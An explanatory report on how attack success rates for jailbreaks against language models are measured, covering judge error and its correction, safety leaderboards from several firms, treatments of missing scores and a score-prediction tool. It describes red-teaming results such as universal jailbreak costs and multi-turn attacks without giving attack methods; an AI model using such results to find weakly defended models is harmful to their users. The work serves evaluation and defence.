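Two rates with matching estimands can still mislead if the requests or the judge are poor. Chu and colleagues' 160 "harmful" requests include one for tips on using adult dating apps. Without any attack, the models complied with 31% to 52% of the set, and with up to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that they were meant to violate. Complying would clearly break the policy for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on such requests partly measures how often a model answers acceptable questions.

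Comparing a model's scores across categories within a benchmark is also risky. If the requests about adult content are mild and those about hate speech are extreme, a model can score worse on adult content without being more prone to that kind of harm. The comparison makes more sense if the requests in each category are a fair sample of what users send.

The judge adds a different kind of error. Let α be the true success rate, TPR (true positive rate) the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR (false positive rate) the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the observed rate is

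observed rate = α·TPR + (1 − α)·FPR.

The first term is the successes that the judge catches and the second is its false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the observed success rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. The judge misses more successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second, so its overall accuracy is the same on both.

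### A worked example of judge error

Judge error can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that two more invented models, Cedar and Elm, each receive 2,000 requests, with one try per request. The true attack success rate is 10% for Cedar and 15% for Elm, so Cedar is safer.

Cedar gives 200 harmful replies and 1,800 harmless ones. The judge has a TPR of 0.9 on Cedar's replies, so it flags 180 of the harmful ones. Its FPR is 0.05, so it also flags 90 of the harmless ones. In total it flags 270 of the 2,000 replies, an observed rate of 13.5%.

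Elm gives 300 harmful replies, but the judge is worse at recognising them. With a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.01, it flags 210 of them and 17 of the 1,700 harmless replies. The total is 227, or 11.4%, so Elm looks safer than Cedar. Testing more requests would make the figures more precise, but they would still be wrong.

A third of Cedar's apparent successes are false alarms. When the true rate is low, most replies are harmless, so even a small false positive rate adds a lot to the score. A model that never gave a harmful reply would still score 5% with this judge.

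Repeated tries make a false alarm more likely. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 39.5% chance of flagging at least one out of 50. A judge that is accurate enough for single replies may therefore be unsuitable for a test that counts an attack as successful if any of 50 tries succeeds.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found this kind of uneven judging in practice. They attacked Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct with 520 requests each and applied eight automatic judges to the same replies. One researcher labelled every reply by hand and found 22 successes against Llama 2 (4.2%) and 26 against Llama 3 (5.0%), which is no real difference.

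HarmBench's classifier detected 17 of the 22 successful attacks against Llama 2 but 10 of the 26 against Llama 3. Most of those it missed were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. It therefore gave attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, which made Llama 3 look safer. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which made Llama 3 look more dangerous, largely because the tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The other six judges' rates for the two models were within one percentage point of each other. The labels came from a single annotator and are not definitive, but the test shows that a judge's error rates can differ between models by enough to change a conclusion.

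### When a rough comparison is good enough

Chouldechova and colleagues present their two conditions as together enough for a meaningful comparison. Two flawed ASRs can still rank systems correctly, and the paper does not measure how often published comparisons get the order wrong. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes a similar criticism, calling the paper's diagnosis qualitative. Wan and colleagues' review of 76 red-teaming papers shows that the circumstances that allow such errors are common. Of those papers, 66 reported an ASR and 23 gave no definition of harm, though a paper with no definition may still reach a correct conclusion.

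Large gaps are more trustworthy than small ones. When Wan and colleagues added a second, much stronger attack, all eight judges scored it higher than the first, by 58 to 91 points. Judges can also agree on the order of the models while disagreeing on the level of harm. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of Bengali requests, two judges assessed the same 15,822 replies and gave overall rates of 53.6% and 50.0%, but they ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). The choice between those two judges therefore seems to make little difference to the ranking, though both could make the same mistakes.

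A reader who knows roughly how accurate the judge is can check whether the gap between two observed rates is large enough to show which true rate is higher. Suppose the judge's TPR is between 0.7 and 0.9 and its FPR between 0.01 and 0.05, as in the example of Cedar and Elm. An observed 13.5% could then come from a true rate between 10% and 18%, and an observed 11.4% from one between about 7% and 15%. These ranges overlap, so either true rate could be the higher one. An observed 40% would imply a true rate between 41% and 57%, which is clearly worse than either. This check is reliable only if the assumed TPR and FPR ranges are realistic. HarmBench's classifier caught only 38% of the successes against Llama 3, far below the minimum TPR of 0.7 assumed here.

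Two rates can also sometimes be compared when the number of tries differs. Suppose one model scores 30% with ten tries per request and another scores 50% with one try, on the same requests and with an accurate judge. Allowing only one try against the first model cannot raise its expected rate, and allowing ten against the second cannot lower its expected rate, so the first is safer at either number of tries. This reasoning fails when the model with more tries has the higher score, as Alder did.

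Red teaming to find out whether a model has a weakness does not require comparing attack success rates, because one confirmed harmful reply is enough to show one. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude this use from their criticism.

### What published data can correct

If a paper gives only an average success rate and the number of tries per request, a reader can calculate limits on the one-try rate but not the rate itself. Alder's rate was 40% after ten independent tries. Its one-try rate would be 5% if every request had the same odds of success, and 40% if some requests always succeeded and the others never did. Birch's one-try rate of 20% falls between those limits, so a reader could not tell from the published figures which model was safer.

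If an evaluator publishes how many of 50 tries succeeded for each request, anyone can calculate the one-try success rate and estimate the rate for ten tries. Estimating the rate for more than 50 tries requires a model of how the chance of success varies between requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that this chance follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The curve's two parameters, once fitted, determine the expected success rate for any number of tries. The forecast's accuracy depends on the assumed shape of the curve, especially for requests that rarely succeed.

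With results for each request, a reader can also drop harmless requests or compare two models on only the requests that both received. Such detail is often missing. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough. They also found that papers often left the definition of their ASR unclear and omitted the calculation from their published code.

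Judge error has a standard correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends and which dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Rearranging the earlier equation gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For Cedar, the corrected rate is (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 10%. For Elm, the same calculation with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.01 gives 15%. This restores the correct order because the calculation uses separate error rates for each model. An evaluator can estimate these rates by having people label a sample of each model's replies.

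Correcting one model's score with error rates measured on another can make a comparison less accurate. If a reader applied Cedar's error rates to Elm, Elm's corrected rate would be 7.5%, and its false lead over Cedar would grow from 2.1 points to 2.5. The same problem occurs in Wan and colleagues' data. Across both Llama models, HarmBench's classifier missed 21 of 48 successes and raised 6 false alarms among the other 992 replies. Correcting both scores with these combined error rates gives 6.9% for Llama 2 and 2.4% for Llama 3, and the gap between them is further from the gap in the human labels than the uncorrected one was.

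Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in a test of knowledge. When one judge marked biology answers, its true positive rate minus its false positive rate was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for another. The correction divides by this difference, so a small difference magnifies any mistake in the error rates. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying the same error rates to different models produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

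The correction also fails when a judge misses most of the harm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only about a fifth of the problems in a system of AI agents handling transactions. With such a judge, the true rate could be substantial even when the measured rate is 0%, and only human checks can set an upper limit on it.

Published errors sometimes show at least which way a score is biased. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, people rechecked 500 of the judge's verdicts and found 43 false alarms but only 3 misses. *SARSteer* therefore treats its ASRs as upper limits on the true rates. That is reasonable for most scores, but not for very high ones. In this sample, the judge missed 1.6% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 13.7% of safe ones, so its misses would outnumber its false alarms if the true rate were above about 89%.

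If two studies defined harm differently but kept the models' replies, a researcher can rescore both sets using one definition and one judge. Rescoring cannot show how a model would have replied to a different system prompt or a stronger attack, so a comparison across those conditions requires a new run.

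## How leaderboards combine results and treat missing tests

Leaderboards that rank models by vulnerability usually combine the results of several tests into one score. Their operators have to decide how much each test counts, what scale to use for the total, and what to do when a model has no result for one of the tests. These decisions can change a model's rank even if every attack success rate (ASR) behind the score is accurate.

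### Averages, weights and scales

Enkrypt AI, a security company, rates models from 0 (risky) to 5 (safe). It runs five tests, covering bias, harmful content, toxicity, insecure code, and information about chemical, biological and similar weapons. The result of each test is the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Enkrypt takes the plain average of the five results and calls it the "NIST Risk Score". The name comes from a NIST list of AI risks, but the calculation is Enkrypt's own.

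The company gives three points for converting this risk score into a rating. A risk score of 0 earns a rating of 5, a score of 25 earns 3, and a score of 62.5 earns 0. All three lie on a straight line:

rating = 5 − 0.08 × risk score.

The scale stops at a risk score of 62.5, although an average of percentages can go up to 100. The formula would give a model with a risk score of 80 a rating of −1.4. Enkrypt doesn't explain the limit, but presumably it either raises negative ratings to zero or has never had a model score above 62.5.

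Individual tests are rated on a different scale, on which an ASR of 100% gives a rating of 0. Enkrypt AI's page for one OpenAI model gives it 3.6 for bias, 4.3 for harmful content, 1.8 for toxicity, 3.2 for weapons information and 4.4 for insecure code, an average of 3.5. If the individual scales are also linear, these ratings correspond to ASRs of about 28%, 14%, 64%, 36% and 12%. Those ASRs average 30.8%, which the overall formula converts to a rating of 2.5, almost a full point below the average of the individual ratings.

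Enkrypt also publishes an "OWASP Score", which weights the same five results using a list of security risks from the non-profit OWASP. Insecure code gets a weight of 18, bias 17 and the other three tests 10 each. Insecure code makes up 28% of this score and toxicity 15%, compared with 20% each in the plain average. For the OpenAI model, the weighting lowers the average risk from 30.8% to about 28.2%, because its worst test counts for less and its best test for more.

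A third figure is the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, divided by its risk score. When the risk score is low, small changes in it have a large effect on the ratio. For a model that scores 80 on MMLU, reducing the risk score from 4 to 2 doubles the ratio from 20 to 40. That two-point difference in attack success could easily come from the wording of the judge's instructions.

Enkrypt AI's documentation page, *LLM Safety Leaderboard*, describes yet another calculation, in which the risk score is the average of four categories: jailbreaks, bias, malware and toxicity. The five-test description comes from a 2025 copy of the leaderboard and the four-category one from a 2026 copy of the documentation, so the method may have changed, or one of the pages may be out of date. To check a rating, a reader first has to find out which description applies.

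Cisco, the networking company, uses a simpler formula. It launched its leaderboard on 23 March 2026, according to The Deep View's *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs*. In the launch post, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that the combined score is the average of the share of single-turn attacks and the share of multi-turn attacks that the model resisted. A single-turn attack is one prompt, while in a multi-turn attack the attacker can adapt over several messages. Scores from 85 to 100 count as "Excellent", 70 to 84 as "Good", 50 to 69 as "Fair" and anything lower as "Poor".

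Shvartsman's *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard* reports scores of 97.8 and 88.8 for Claude Opus 4.5 and a combined score of 93.3, which fits the formula because it is the average of the two.

A later Cisco report, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), gives the ASRs of 15 models that are available only through their developers' services. The table shows the results of applying the leaderboard's formula to six of them. "NR" marks the version of Grok with its reasoning mode off.

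| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Combined score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 93.3 | Excellent |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 86.3 | Excellent |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | 79.0 | Good |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 54.3 | Fair |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | 53.8 | Fair |
| Grok 4.1 Fast NR | 34.2% | 88.3% | 38.8 | Poor |

Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite have nearly the same combined score, but Gemini resists most single-prompt attacks and is vulnerable to multi-turn ones, while the opposite is true of Nova Lite. A company choosing a model for a chat service, where users can keep trying, would care much more about the multi-turn score than the combined score. GPT-5.4 is in the top band although about a quarter of multi-turn attacks on it succeeded.

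The equal split between single-turn and multi-turn results is a judgment about their importance, since each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts but only about 466 multi-turn attacks. If Cisco had pooled all the attempts, GPT-5.4 would have scored about 93, because single-turn prompts would have made up most of the total. Giving multi-turn attacks half the weight seems more sensible than pooling, since they are closer to what a determined attacker does, but one could argue for giving them more.

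Operators also change their weights. RiskRubric, a rating scheme from the Cloud Security Alliance, scores AI models from 0 to 100 on six "pillars" and converts the result to a letter grade. In 2026 the alliance announced that it would cut the weight of security from 25% to 20% and of reliability and privacy from 20% to 16% each, and raise transparency and safety from 15% to 16% each. It also decided to replace the reputation pillar with "excessive agency", which examines whether a service stays within its permitted scope. The other weights imply that reputation counted for 5% and its replacement will count for 16%. A service's grade can therefore change when its behaviour has not, and an old grade can be compared with a new one only if someone recalculates the old grade from the pillar scores.

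### Scores that move while the model stays the same

F5, another security company, publishes a monthly ranking of models by its Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI). A higher score means a safer model. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards* explains that the index is meant to improve on the ASR, which counts a trivial attack and a sophisticated one equally. CASI accounts for how complex an attack has to be and how much computing power it needs to succeed. F5 doesn't give the formula, the weights or the number of attacks, so nobody outside the company can recalculate a CASI score or work out what a five-point difference means.

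A second score, the Agentic Resistance Score (ARS), comes from attacks by teams of AI agents on a whole system. It runs from 0 to 100 and combines how skilled an attacker has to be, how long the system holds out, and how much a failed attack reveals about the defences. F5 gives no formula for ARS either.

F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) lists a "Risk-to-Performance Ratio" beside each score. Judging from the August 2026 tables, this figure is a weighted sum rather than a ratio. In all 20 rows, it equals 60% of the security score plus 40% of the performance score, after rounding. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, has a CASI of 97.40 and a performance score of 23.7%, which gives 0.584 + 0.095 = 0.679, or 0.68 after rounding. A gain of 4.5 points in performance therefore offsets a loss of 3 points in CASI.

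CASI scores can move a long way from month to month. Four models appear in every CASI table from May to August 2026:

| Model | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 82.68 | 92.37 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |

All four scores fell in June and recovered in August. A change in the test is a more likely explanation than three companies all weakening their models in one month and repairing them in another, particularly as F5 adds more than 10,000 attack prompts to its library each month. GPT-OSS 120b's score also fell, from 75.78 in April to 64.33 in June. OpenAI had released that model for download, so its weights were fixed, but the service hosting it could still have changed.

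F5's commentary nevertheless describes the June drop as a decline in the models. Comparing one model's May score with another's June score means comparing results from two different tests. The gap between two models scored in the same month also varies from month to month. Haiku led GPT-5.4 Nano by 6.8 points in May, 18.9 in June and 5.7 in August.

The ARS tables have the opposite problem, because F5 almost certainly carried old results forward in them. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored exactly 94.57 in every table from November 2025 to June 2026, and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored exactly 87.34 from October to June. Repeated tests with autonomous attackers would be very unlikely to give the same score to two decimal places for eight or nine months. The date above a table is therefore its publication date, and some of its results may be much older. The CASI table for February 2026 may also be misdated,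 since it repeats April's ten rows.

F5 Labs lists only ten models in each table, which makes absences hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest ARS in July, at 98.26, but is missing from the August table, where the tenth model scored 83.09. F5 doesn't explain whether the model's score fell by more than 15 points in a month or it left the model out for some other reason.

0DIN, which pays outside researchers for attacks that work on AI models, publishes a plain ASR with the counts behind it. In a September 2026 copy of 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings*, GPT-5.4 is the most vulnerable model, with 492 successes in 1,385 probes (test attacks), or 36%. Readers can see from the counts that the models did not all face the same number of probes. Gemini 3.5 Flash faced 1,683 and GPT-5 mini 1,598.

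This matters more when two models' scores are close. Suppose the 1,385 probes are a subset of the larger sets. Even if all of Gemini's 309 successes came from that subset, its rate there would be 22%, well below GPT-5.4's. The order of GPT-5 mini, at 17%, and Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 14%, is less certain. GPT-5 mini received 213 probes that Haiku did not. If more than 43% of those succeeded, GPT-5 mini would do better than Haiku on the probes that both received.

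A model can also have two different rates on the same site. Grok 4.20 has an ASR of 34% in the ranking (465 successes in 1,385 probes), but 0DIN's *grok-4-20* gives 18.9%, pooled from 21,359 probes over 13 scans. The ranking probably uses a single scan, since 1,385 probes is about the size of one, but the labels don't make this clear. The 34% figure puts the model in 0DIN's "High" risk band, and the 18.9% figure puts it in "Moderate".

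The average vulnerability rate across 0DIN's models fell from 18.0% in a July copy of 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* to 7.2% in September. The list of models had changed, so the fall does not necessarily reflect an improvement in safety. Four of the five most vulnerable models in July, with rates from 34% to 62%, are not in September's top five, although their July scores would have placed them there. If 0DIN dropped those four and the July average was a simple mean over 22 models, removing them would by itself have lowered the average to about 12%. The fifth, GPT-5.4, had the same count in both months.

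### What the operators disclose

The table covers the ranking and method pages described above, together with Cisco's May report.

| Operator | Dates | Sample sizes | Intervals | Untested models or tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI | None | None | None | One test outside the average reads "TBD"; no rule for a gap in the five |
| F5 | Month of each table, not of each test | None | None | Ten models listed; no reasons for absences |
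| 0DIN | Time since the last update | Successes and probes for each model | None | Number of models scanned; no reasons for absences |
| Cisco | Report dated 27 May 2026 | 2,006 single-turn prompts per model; 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total | For each ASR in the report, but not for the combined score | Plans to add models; no rule for a missing half |

Cisco discloses the most. Conley and Chang put the largest margin of error for a single-turn ASR at ±2.11 points, and they warn that the order of the models could change in a new run. They also flag results based on very little data. When they split the multi-turn attacks by topic, most combinations of model and topic had only five attacks, so the rate could only be a multiple of 20%. Such a rate is nearly as uninformative as a missing result for ranking one model against another.

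Even for Cisco, the record of how the scores were produced is incomplete. Conley and Chang took the success labels from the company's existing data without rechecking them, and they do not report the mix of human and automatic judging. Sambamoorthy and colleagues note that some cloud providers' filters could not be switched off, so a score may partly measure the filter.

### Six ways to treat an empty cell

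All four operators run the tests themselves, so the usual gap is a model that nobody has tested at all. Leaderboards that collect results from developers' reports and papers have a bigger problem, because they need one number for each model and most models will have results on only some of the tests.

Suppose a leaderboard gives two tests equal weight and scores them from 0 to 100, where higher means safer. Two invented models, Hazel and Rowan, both score 90 on the first test. Rowan scores 70 on the second, so its overall score is 80. Hazel has no result on the second test, where the median score is 60.

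Most treatments of the gap turn out to be the same formula with a different assumption about the missing result. Let c be the share of the total weight that belongs to tests the model has taken, A its average on those tests, and f the value that the operator assumes for the rest. Then

overall score = c × A + (1 − c) × f.

For Hazel, c is 0.5 and A is 90.

| Treatment | Assumed value f | Hazel's overall score | Position against Rowan (80) |
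|---|---|---|---|
| Spread the weight over the other tests | 90, Hazel's own average | 90 | Above |
| Enter zero | 0 | 45 | Below |
| Enter the group median | 60 | 75 | Below |
| Blend the median evenly with Hazel's average | 75 | 82.5 | Above |
| Require full coverage | None | None | Unranked |
| Widen the interval | Anything from 0 to 100 | 45 to 95 | Undecided |

*Spreading the weight*, or reweighting, is the same as averaging whatever results exist. EKI, the Estonian language institute, does this on its leaderboard of language tests and says that models with missing benchmarks are "not penalised". As the formula shows, reweighting amounts to guessing that the model would score as well on the missing test as on the others. This is reasonable when the tests are about equally hard. If the missing test is much harder, the model gets credit for a result that hardly any model achieves. EKI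 also publishes the number of benchmarks behind each average, so readers can at least see which scores are based on few tests.

*Entering zero* treats an untested model as if it had failed completely, provided that higher scores mean greater safety. This gives developers a strong reason to supply the result, but it can put a safe new model below a dangerous one that has taken every test. On a scale of attack success, zero is the best possible result, so the equivalent penalty is to enter 100%. A spreadsheet that reads blanks as zeros would make untested models look safer on that scale. Under a formula like Enkrypt's, a model with an ASR of 30% on four tests and a blank on the fifth would have an average risk of 24% instead of 30%, and its rating would rise from 2.6 to 3.1.

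*Entering the group median* assumes that the model is typical. This is often a better guess than zero, but it doesn't take the model's other results into account. It lowers the overall scores of strong models and raises those of weak ones. If Hazel had scored 40 on the first test instead of 90, the median would raise its overall score to 50.

*Blending* the median with the model's own average is a compromise between those two assumptions. The even split is arbitrary. An operator with enough data could choose the proportion by hiding known results and checking which blend comes closest to them. The operator could also predict the missing score from the pattern of all the published scores.

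*Requiring full coverage* avoids any assumption about missing scores. HELM Safety works this way in practice, since Stanford ran all five benchmarks on every model in the table. However, this approach leaves many models unranked, and a leaderboard that relies on published results might have almost no models left, since most combinations of model and benchmark have no public score. An operator can ease the problem by requiring a small core of tests and reporting the others separately.

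*Widening the interval* keeps the model in the table and shows how much the missing result could change its score. If nothing is known about Hazel's second result, its overall score could be anywhere from 45 to 95, and nobody can tell whether it is safer than Rowan. The width of this interval is 100 × (1 − c), so a missing test with little weight adds little uncertainty. If the missing test carried only 10% of the weight, Hazel's score would be between 81 and 91. Rowan would score 88 under the same weights, so the order would still be undecided.

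The operator could narrow the interval further by assuming Hazel's missing score lies in the range where most models score. With equal weights and a range of 40 to 80, the overall score would be between 65 and 85. This narrower interval is more useful for ranking, but it again assumes Hazel resembles the models that have taken the test.

One safety leaderboard reports a lower bound, rather than a made-up number, when it has no exact result. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of $58 for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so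 it reported that finding one by this method would probably cost more than $14,000.

That lower limit is enough to rank both models above Grok 4.5, but not to rank them against each other. If FAR.AI had entered exactly $14,000 for both, a reader could have concluded that they were equally secure. FAR.AI also warns that the figures apply to its own tools and that a skilled attacker could do better.

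### How reweighting rewards silence

The choice of treatment matters most when results are missing not at random, meaning for reasons connected with the results themselves. Suppose Hazel's developer ran the second test, got 50, and decided not to publish it. Hazel's true overall score is 70, below Rowan's 80. Reweighting gives it 90, so withholding the bad result raises Hazel's score by 20 points and puts it ahead of Rowan, the safer model.

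Removing a below-average number always raises the average, so under reweighting a developer gains by withholding any result that is worse than the model's average on the other tests. The gain is larger when the withheld result is worse. A developer that publishes everything is at a disadvantage, even if its models are safer.

If Grok 4's low HarmBench result were missing from HELM Safety, reweighting the other four tests would raise its overall score from 0.84 to about 0.95. Stanford ran all five tests and published the results, but a leaderboard that relied on what developers chose to report would have no protection against such an omission.

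The other treatments change the incentive to withhold results. Withholding a result helps whenever the true result is lower than f, the value that the operator puts in its place. With the group median, Hazel's developer still gains by hiding a 50, because the leaderboard replaces it with 60, but the gain is only 5 points. An even blend replaces it with 75, for a gain of 12.5 points. Entering zero removes the incentive, since no result can be lower. If the leaderboard requires full coverage, a model with a missing result isn't ranked, which a developer with a very poor result might still prefer.

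The group median is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because it is also calculated from published results. If seven models have true scores of 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a test, their median is 60. If the developers of the two weakest models don't publish their results, the median of the remaining five is 70, and the leaderboard assigns 70 to the two models that scored 30 and 40. As more developers withhold low scores, the score assigned to their models rises.

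Reweighting is much less of a problem when the gaps have nothing to do with the scores. If an independent evaluator tests models in order of release and hasn't reached the newest one, the missing result is as likely to be good as bad, and the main concern is whether the missing test is harder than the others. An operator therefore needs to know why a result is missing before choosing how to fill the gap. If a developer is known to have run a test and not reported the result, a value below the median is probably the better guess.

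### BenchLM's change of method

Missing tests can also count against the model with more results. BenchLM, a general leaderboard rather than a safety one, is the only source for the figures that follow. In July 2026 it ranked Qwen3.7 Max below Qwen3.7 Plus, although Max had won 27 of the 32 benchmarks on which both models had scores. The site introduced a new method that changed 170 of its 272 scores, then replaced that method ten days later.

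A model can win most of the shared tests and still rank lower. Suppose one model averages 80 on 32 tests and another averages 78 on the same tests. The first has also taken eight harder tests, on which it averages 40. Reweighting gives the first model 72 and the second 78, so the first ranks lower only because it has more results. The order could also reverse even if both models had taken every test, if the 27 wins were narrow and the five losses were large or fell on heavily weighted tests.

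A simple check for such cases is to compare each pair of models on only the tests both have taken, looking at the margins as well as the number of wins. This can't always replace an overall score, because when every pair shares a different set of tests, the first model can be ahead of the second, the second ahead of the third and the third ahead of the first. But if a pair's order on the shared tests contradicts the ranking, that is a good sign that missing results or weights are determining which of the two ranks higher.

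The ten-day interval matters as much as the original anomaly to anyone quoting a leaderboard. Two people who copied a model's BenchLM score in the same month could have recorded different numbers, each correct under the method used on the day it was copied. A quoted score therefore needs the site's name, the date and the version of the method.

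## How a missing score is predicted from published scores

A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others, so its published results give some information about tests it hasn't taken. BenchPress, the prediction tool that Zeng and Papailiopoulos released in June 2026, uses that information to estimate every missing score in a large table of public results. In their main test, half of its estimates fell within about 4.6 points of the published score on a 100-point scale. Nearly all the scores in the table measure capability, so that figure may not hold for safety benchmarks.

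The table is a *score matrix*, with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Statisticians call filling in its empty cells matrix completion. The best-known use is in recommending films, where a streaming service has each viewer's ratings for a few films and estimates the rest from the ratings of viewers with similar tastes. BenchPress adapts a method from that field, treating models as the viewers and benchmarks as the films.

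### Collecting and filtering the scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with a few recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They collected the scores in each model's release post, system card (the developer's report on the model's testing and risks), technical report and page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. These documents usually compare the model with its rivals, so they added those rivals and repeated the search until they found no new models. They filled some of the remaining gaps with scores from six public leaderboards.

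Sources often give different scores for the same model and benchmark. BenchPress prefers the score from the release post, followed by the system card, the technical report, the Hugging Face page and leaderboards, in that order. If two sources are of the same kind, it uses the newer one. The unused scores stay in the record as alternatives. For example, one record lists GPT-5.2's score on a mathematics test as 100, taken from OpenAI's release post, with a 99 from a model card as an alternative.

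This order puts a developer's announcement ahead of an independent leaderboard, so any optimism in developers' scores carries over into the estimates.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two conflicting figures for the share of scores that come from a model's own developer. They write that roughly half come from other sources, but in their chart of the same scores, about four in five come from the developer's own materials. They don't explain the difference. The chart may count scores from any developer's documents, including those listed for a rival's model. If so, about 50% of the scores come from the model's own developer, 30% from rivals' documents and 20% from leaderboards and similar sites. Some of the scores in rivals' documents could be copied from the model's own developer.

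The raw matrix had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with scores in only 7.6% of its cells. Zeng and Papailiopoulos first merged near-duplicates, such as one model tested at two levels of reasoning effort. Otherwise BenchPress could have predicted one version's scores almost directly from the other's and appeared more accurate than it is. They then dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8. The final matrix has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores in 2,604 of its 11,172 cells (23.3%).

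Setting a minimum number of published scores for models in the test has a modest effect on accuracy. The median error is 4.9 points with no minimum and 3.8 with the strictest minimum tested. However, the models that most need estimates often have only a few published scores, and a minimum excludes them from the test.

### From known scores to an estimate

BenchPress first converts each percentage score s with the *logit transform*, log(s/(100 − s)), where log is the natural logarithm. The transform stretches both ends of the scale because gains there are harder to achieve than gains in the middle. Going from 50 to 55 adds 0.20 on the new scale, while going from 90 to 95 adds 0.75. The transform is infinite at 0 and 100, so BenchPress moves those scores slightly inwards. It leaves non-percentage results, such as chess-style ratings, unchanged.

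It then standardises the scores on each benchmark to put easy and hard tests on a common scale. It subtracts the average of the known results from each score and divides the difference by the results' standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. A standardised score of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above that benchmark's average.

The prediction for model m on benchmark b is

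x̂(m,b) = x̄ + (x̄(m) − x̄) + (x̄(b) − x̄) + u₁(m)·v₁(b) + u₂(m)·v₂(b).

Here x̂(m,b) is the predicted score on the standardised scale, and x̄ is the average of all known standardised scores. The average of the model's known scores is x̄(m), and the average on the benchmark is x̄(b). The first bracket, the *model offset*, measures how strong the model is overall. The second, the *benchmark offset*, measures how high scores on that benchmark tend to be.

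Standardising sets every benchmark's average to zero, so x̄ and x̄(b) are both zero. The prediction is therefore the model's average standardised score plus the last two terms. BenchPress accounts for the benchmark's difficulty when it converts the result back to an ordinary score.

The last two terms are the *two-factor correction*. Each model has two numbers, u₁(m) and u₂(m), and each benchmark has two, v₁(b) and v₂(b). The correction raises the estimate when the model's numbers fit the benchmark's and lowers it when they don't. This allows for a model that is better at coding than its overall strength suggests. BenchPress works out all the numbers from the known scores, so nobody labels the factors "coding" or "mathematics".

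To do so, it looks for the values of u and v that minimise

the sum of squared errors on the known scores + 0.1 × the sum of the squares of every u and v.

The second part is a penalty that keeps the corrections small unless the known scores clearly support larger ones. The program uses *alternating least squares*, which holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed while finding the best numbers for the models, then does the reverse, and repeats. The result can depend on the random starting values, so BenchPress averages ten runs.

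Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the number of factors by hiding known scores and predicting them with a related method. Two factors gave the lowest error. They also found that two factors explained more than 90% of the differences between models in blocks of the matrix with no missing scores. This second finding is weaker evidence because the blocks are small. The block with the most benchmarks (13) has only six models, and two factors can fairly easily describe most of the variation among so few.

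The strongest pattern in the completed matrix is general capability, which goes with higher scores on all 133 benchmarks. The second strongest separates benchmarks for coding and long documents from those for competition mathematics and web research. This second pattern doesn't follow overall strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks higher on it than the much newer GPT-5.5.

Finally, BenchPress multiplies the prediction by the benchmark's standard deviation and adds back the benchmark's average to get a value y. It then reverses the logit transform, which gives an estimated score of 100/(1 + e^(−y)).

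### A worked prediction

Suppose two invented models, Maple and Oak, have scores on tests A and B, and a new model, Aspen, has a score only on test A. The example leaves out the two-factor correction because three models are far too few to estimate it.

| Model | Score on A | Logit | Standardised | Score on B | Logit | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple | 80 | 1.39 | 1.26 | 60 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
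| Oak | 60 | 0.41 | −1.18 | 40 | −0.41 | −1.00 |
| Aspen | 70 | 0.85 | −0.08 | Missing | | |

The three logits for test A average 0.88 and have a standard deviation of 0.40. Aspen's logit is 0.85, so its standardised score is (0.85 − 0.88)/0.40, or about −0.08. Aspen has no other known results, so its average standardised score is also about −0.08, and this is its predicted standardised score on test B.

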